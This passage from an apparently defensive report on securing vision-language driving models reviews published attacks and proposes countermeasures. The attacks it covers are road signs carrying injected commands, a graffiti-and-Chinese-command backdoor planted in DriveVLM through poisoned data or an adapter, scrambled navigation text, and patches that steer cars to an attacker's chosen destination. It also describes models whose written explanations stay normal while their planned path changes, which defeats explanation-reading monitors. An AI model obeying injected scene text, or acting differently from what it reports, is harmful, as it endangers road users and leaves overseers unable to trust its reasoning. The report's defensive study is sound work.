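| DriveLM, new street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new street images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the attacker's command for a third of the street images even when there was no sign, so the last column alone overstates the attack's effect on it. GPT-4o was easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability. The robot-car figures appear to count commands given for photographs from the car's camera, so they are not crash rates.

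The team also tested a drone in a flight simulator, where it had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and the other covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof carried a sign declaring it safe, the drone landed there in 92 per cent of runs.

One of GPT-4o's explanations in the robot-car test shows how the attack works. It included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe. The model converts words on a sign and words in a genuine command into the same internal form, which does not reliably preserve the difference between them.

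The weakness is common in vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading written words reduced the accuracy of 99 of them by an average of 26 per cent. But Burbano and colleagues tested neither Alpamayo nor XPeng's model, so the same signs may not work on them at the same rates.

Language models can also help a car resist attacks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used one to train ordinary sign classifiers. In one test, researchers stuck printed bars on a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four classifiers trained the usual way read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, while those trained with the language model did so in 12. This was a small test on one sign, from less than 5 metres away, and the attacker did not adapt to the new training.

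### A backdoor that needs graffiti and a second language

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in DriveVLM, a research model that answers questions about driving scenes and plans what to do. The backdoor was triggered only when there was graffiti on a wall and the command was in Chinese instead of English.

On the larger version of DriveVLM, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time on average with only 2.5 per cent of the training data poisoned, and the backdoor never activated without the trigger. The researchers added the graffiti digitally, so the experiment does not show whether real paint would work in rain or at an angle. The attacker must also get a Chinese command to the car, which a passenger could do more easily than a passer-by.

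The poisoned model scored 5.49 points higher than the clean one on ordinary questions, measured by how closely its wording matched reference answers. This score is a poor guide to how well a model drives, but a buyer who used it to screen models would have preferred the one with the backdoor.

### Tracing the whole family of models

Checking the origin of data also applies to these models, but there is more to trace. Alpamayo-R1 started from Cosmos-Reason, a general model that had learned partly from explanations produced by DeepSeek-R1, a language model from another company. Software also wrote some of the driving explanations used to train Alpamayo-R1. The bill of materials should therefore name the base model and every model that produced labels.

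It should also list adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change a large model's behaviour without altering its original parameters. Wang, Liang and colleagues put their backdoor in an adapter. A buyer could confirm that the original model's hash is correct and still install the backdoor.

The later, smaller training stages deserve the most scrutiny because an attacker needs to alter less data to poison them. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving, so poisoning 2.5 per cent of that would mean altering 2,000 hours. In a carmaker's fine-tuning set of 4,000 examples, the same share is only 100.

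KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA published the model's parameters but not its training data or recipe, so buyers cannot inspect those 80,000 hours. KE:SAI released a much smaller driving model with its complete training recipe, which takes less than a day to run on one server. A company could use such a recipe to train a model on data it has checked, and to retrain from scratch if it later found poisoned examples.

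NCSC's advice to consider what attackers can learn from a press release also matters more now. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) presents an attack that needs access only to the public base model the target was built from. NVIDIA names the base models of its driving models, so carmakers that use those driving models cannot rely on keeping the base model secret. Their testers should test against adversarial patches designed using the base model.

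### Checking images and commands

The principle on filtering inputs needs rewording, because a sign is still readable after JPEG compression. Deleting all text from the images would stop the sign attack, but it would also stop the car from reading a road worker's handwritten "road closed" notice. Burbano and colleagues reject both this defence and requiring proof of every instruction's origin for open streets, because nobody can specify in advance which strangers a car may need to obey.

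Filtering works better on commands that reach the model as digital text. In *ReasonBreak*, researchers randomly scrambled words, changed capital letters or altered characters in the navigation commands given to Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, and left the camera images unchanged. In simulation, the cars strayed significantly farther from the correct path in up to 72 per cent of runs. A run counted even if the extra error lasted for only part of it, so this figure is not a crash rate either.

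Simple rules for cleaning up the text greatly reduced the problem. Speech recognition can garble commands even without an attacker, so carmakers have good reason to add such rules anyway. They could also restrict the navigation software to sending commands from a fixed list. That would also block the translated half of Wang, Liang and colleagues' trigger, unless passengers can speak to the driving model directly.

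### Comparing sensors and testing the vehicle

Checking that sensors agree still helps against patches. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence that compares what a robot arm's camera shows with the arm's measurements of its movement. Under one patch attack, a widely used robot model completed none of its tasks in one set of 100 trials. With the defence, it completed 64 per cent. A car could similarly compare the motion in its camera images with its wheel speed, but the gain might not be as large on a road.

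A readable sign creates no such disagreement between sensors because, like the cones in Denver, it is really there. Radar would still detect the obstacle behind a "proceed" sign, so a separate collision check should be able to overrule the language model. Lambert notes that NVIDIA's Alpamayo software combines the reasoning model with conventional perception and planning. A buyer should ask whether the reasoning model or the conventional software controls the brakes when they disagree.

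Whole-vehicle testing also applies to driving systems built on language models, but the tests need new controls and a new measure of harm. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), researchers placed 20 written attacks in front of a robot, as well as a harmless note reading "Have a nice day!" If the harmless note causes the same error as an attack, the cause is the note's presence rather than its wording. Testers should also vary an attack sign's language and colours. Burbano and colleagues show one sign that failed until they changed its colours, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that a vehicle is resistant.

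A new measure of attacks on these systems is where the car ends up. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's car drove ahead of the victim's car and displayed patches that steered it to a destination the attacker chose. This worked on 34 of 39 simulated routes, and the researchers also demonstrated it on a small physical car. The attacker's and victim's cars were both meant to obey traffic rules throughout, so a test that counted only collisions and traffic offences could have found nothing wrong.

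### Monitoring a model by reading its explanations

NVIDIA's researchers say written explanations can help with monitoring, since other software could check them while the car drives. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that the explanations also affect the car's planned path. Inserting text about braking into the reasoning of Alpamayo models shortened the path, while text about accelerating lengthened it. Some insertions caused crashes when the hazard was not obvious enough in the images.

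But an explanation can look normal when the path is wrong. *ReasonBreak* found only a weak link between explanation and path under attack. Sometimes the explanation changed and the path did not, so a monitor that read only explanations would raise a false alarm. At other times the path changed a lot while the explanation hardly changed, and the monitor would miss the attack. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) studies the same mismatch in Alpamayo 1.5, using recorded drives.

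Alpamayo 2 Edge makes this kind of monitoring harder because it writes nothing during routine driving. If an attack made a dangerous scene look routine, there might be no explanation to check. The monitoring principle should therefore be that engineers log explanations for investigators but base alarms on the planned path, for example by checking whether it crosses an object that radar has detected.

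### Two missing principles

Principles for object detectors don't cover who may give the vehicle orders. *QuISE* (2026) distinguishes text that a model treats as evidence about a scene from text that it treats as an instruction. On a road, the two overlap. A stop sign is both, so a rule to ignore instructions in the scene would be dangerous.

A better rule limits what text can change. During design, the safety manager lists which kinds of text may affect the vehicle and how. A sign may slow the vehicle, stop it or permit it to move, but no sign may override the collision check or raise the vehicle's maximum speed. If a sign would divert the vehicle from its planned route and neither the map nor a traffic service confirms the diversion, a remote operator decides. The head of testing keeps the results of trials with a sign that gives a command, a harmless sign and no sign.

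Under this rule, someone can still stop the car with a false "stop" sign. The same compromise lets people trap robotaxis with cones, and in both cases remote staff need a way to free the car. An uncrewed boat whose lookout model can read also needs this rule, since anyone can hang a banner from a bridge.

The other missing principle is a limit on response time. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words in a scene that make a robot's model reason for too long and respond late. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.6 metres in the 190 milliseconds that Alpamayo 2 Edge may need to plan a path. If an attack tripled that time, the car would travel almost 8 metres before it had a new path. The designer should set a deadline for each path and have a simpler planner slow the car when the model misses it. Testers should record the longest response time as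 well as the average.

### What should prompt a revision

The NCSC took almost two years to revise its principles, so a company that waits for the next edition will act too late. Each company needs its own list of events that prompt a review.

| Trigger | Example | What to recheck first |
|---|---|---|
| New model | XPeng's reduced model for older cars, due from December 2026 | Every known attack, on the older computer |
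| New sensor | Radar on a boat that had only a camera | What happens when the sensors disagree |
| New operating area | A car developed in China driving in Paris | Local signs, languages and street art |
| Newly published attack | Patches designed on the base model alone | The complete vehicle against that attack |
| Incident | A fleet trapped by cones | The incident, and the opposite mistake |
| Cheaper attack tools | Image generators that design false signs | Attacks once rated too difficult to matter |

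XPeng's reduced model shows why the first trigger should be broad. Engineers made it by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The two may drive alike on ordinary roads but fail on different signs, so test results for one are not evidence about the other.

One named person should own the principles and decide within a fixed time whether an event calls for a change. This person should not also be responsible for release dates or for the distance the fleet drives, because a review can delay a release and reduce that distance. After a change, the testers attack the vehicle again, as RED-AI requires. The owner should also review the principles every few months even if no event has prompted it, because attack tools get cheaper gradually and there might be no single event to prompt a review.

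### Threat catalogues that change

The owner cannot read every paper on attacks, but two public catalogues can help. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives attacks consistent names and sorts them by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, so it is a good framework for a company's own list. NIST plans to update it every year, but in May 2026 the OECD's policy database still listed the March 2025 edition.

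MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, changes faster. The American non-profit MITRE runs it and includes countermeasures and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue now has monthly releases, and that one project helped add or update more than 45 techniques. When OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks with little human oversight, raised new security concerns, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on it to the catalogue and looked for steps that many attackers depend on.

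Each technique in ATLAS also has a maturity level. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in research (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). A company can use these levels to decide what to test first, but it should not skip a feasible attack that could cause a crash just because nobody has reported the attack in service.

Neither catalogue is detailed enough to serve as a test plan for a vehicle. A single ATLAS entry, copied by the threat-sharing project MISP, covers patterns on stickers and T-shirts, disguises, decoys, laser pointers and light bulbs. Many recent ATLAS entries concern chatbots and software agents. Each month, the owner should record whether each new entry applies to the vehicle and turn the relevant ones into specific tests. The remaining tests will come from papers on driving models.

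### Restricting operation until a fix works

Repairing a large driving model can take weeks, so the company needs a rule for the meantime. For example, if an attack makes the complete vehicle do something dangerous in a test, the owner of the principles could have one day to restrict operation to conditions in which the attack fails. A car might drive more slowly or avoid certain streets, and a boat might keep a remote operator on watch. If the attack could plausibly kill someone and the team cannot test it quickly, the restriction should start before the test.

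The rule must also define when the restriction ends; otherwise commercial pressure will determine it. For example, the repaired vehicle might have to withstand the attack in 59 runs out of 59, which would show with 95 per cent confidence that the attack succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time. Testers should vary the attack between runs so that a repair that works against only one pattern does not pass. The vehicle must also repeat and pass its earlier attack tests and ordinary driving tests.

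Someone could abuse such a rule by publishing an exaggerated attack to force a competitor's fleet to slow down. Requiring that the attack be shown to work on a complete vehicle limits this, because many attacks that fool a model have no dangerous effect on a car. The competitor would then lose at most a few days of normal service.

### The cost of frequent updates

Updates can remove one weakness and increase another. NVIDIA added reinforcement learning when it trained Alpamayo 1.5, and *ReasonBreak* found that this made the model more robust in normal use but could worsen the consequences of a successful attack. In *VLADriveBench*, inserted text also affected Alpamayo 1.5 more than the earlier model, probably because the new training had tied its path more closely to its reasoning. The paper describes the sizes of these effects as upper bounds because the simulator's images differed from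 the real ones used in training.

Each update also takes testing time, and a change to an approved function sends a carmaker back to the authority. The best frequency therefore depends on how much harm a delay does compared with an update. Suppose *a* relevant attacks appear each year at random times, each day without a repair costs *e*, each update costs *f* in testing and new faults, and the company releases *n* evenly spaced updates a year. An attack then waits half an interval for its repair on average, so:

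yearly cost = 365*ae*/(2*n*) + *fn*

The table below uses made-up values of four attacks a year, a cost of 1 per day of delay and a cost of 20 per update. The last column assumes that the company restricts operation while it waits, which lowers the daily cost, including lost business, to 0.3.

| Updates a year | Yearly cost without restrictions | Yearly cost with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 239 |
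| 3 | 303 | 133 |
| 6 | 242 | 157 |
| 12 | 301 | 258 |
| 52 | 1,054 | 1,044 |

In this example, restricting operation lowers the best number of updates from six a year to three and cuts the total cost by almost half. A company that can restrict operation quickly therefore does not have to rush its repairs. The formula leaves out urgent updates outside the schedule, which are still worthwhile when an attack is dangerous and no restriction would contain it.

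Releasing an update to part of the fleet first can catch ordinary faults. If an update causes a serious fault once every 100,000 miles, a tenth of a fleet the size of Waymo's would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it within about five days. But ordinary driving will rarely reveal a new weakness to attack, so a gradual release cannot replace the attack tests.

A carmaker can also prepare for the delay that approval causes by including the restricted modes in its first application, such as one with a lower top speed or one that ignores diversions until an operator confirms them. If the authority approves these modes along with the normal one, the carmaker can switch to them the day an attack appears and seek approval for the repaired model afterwards.
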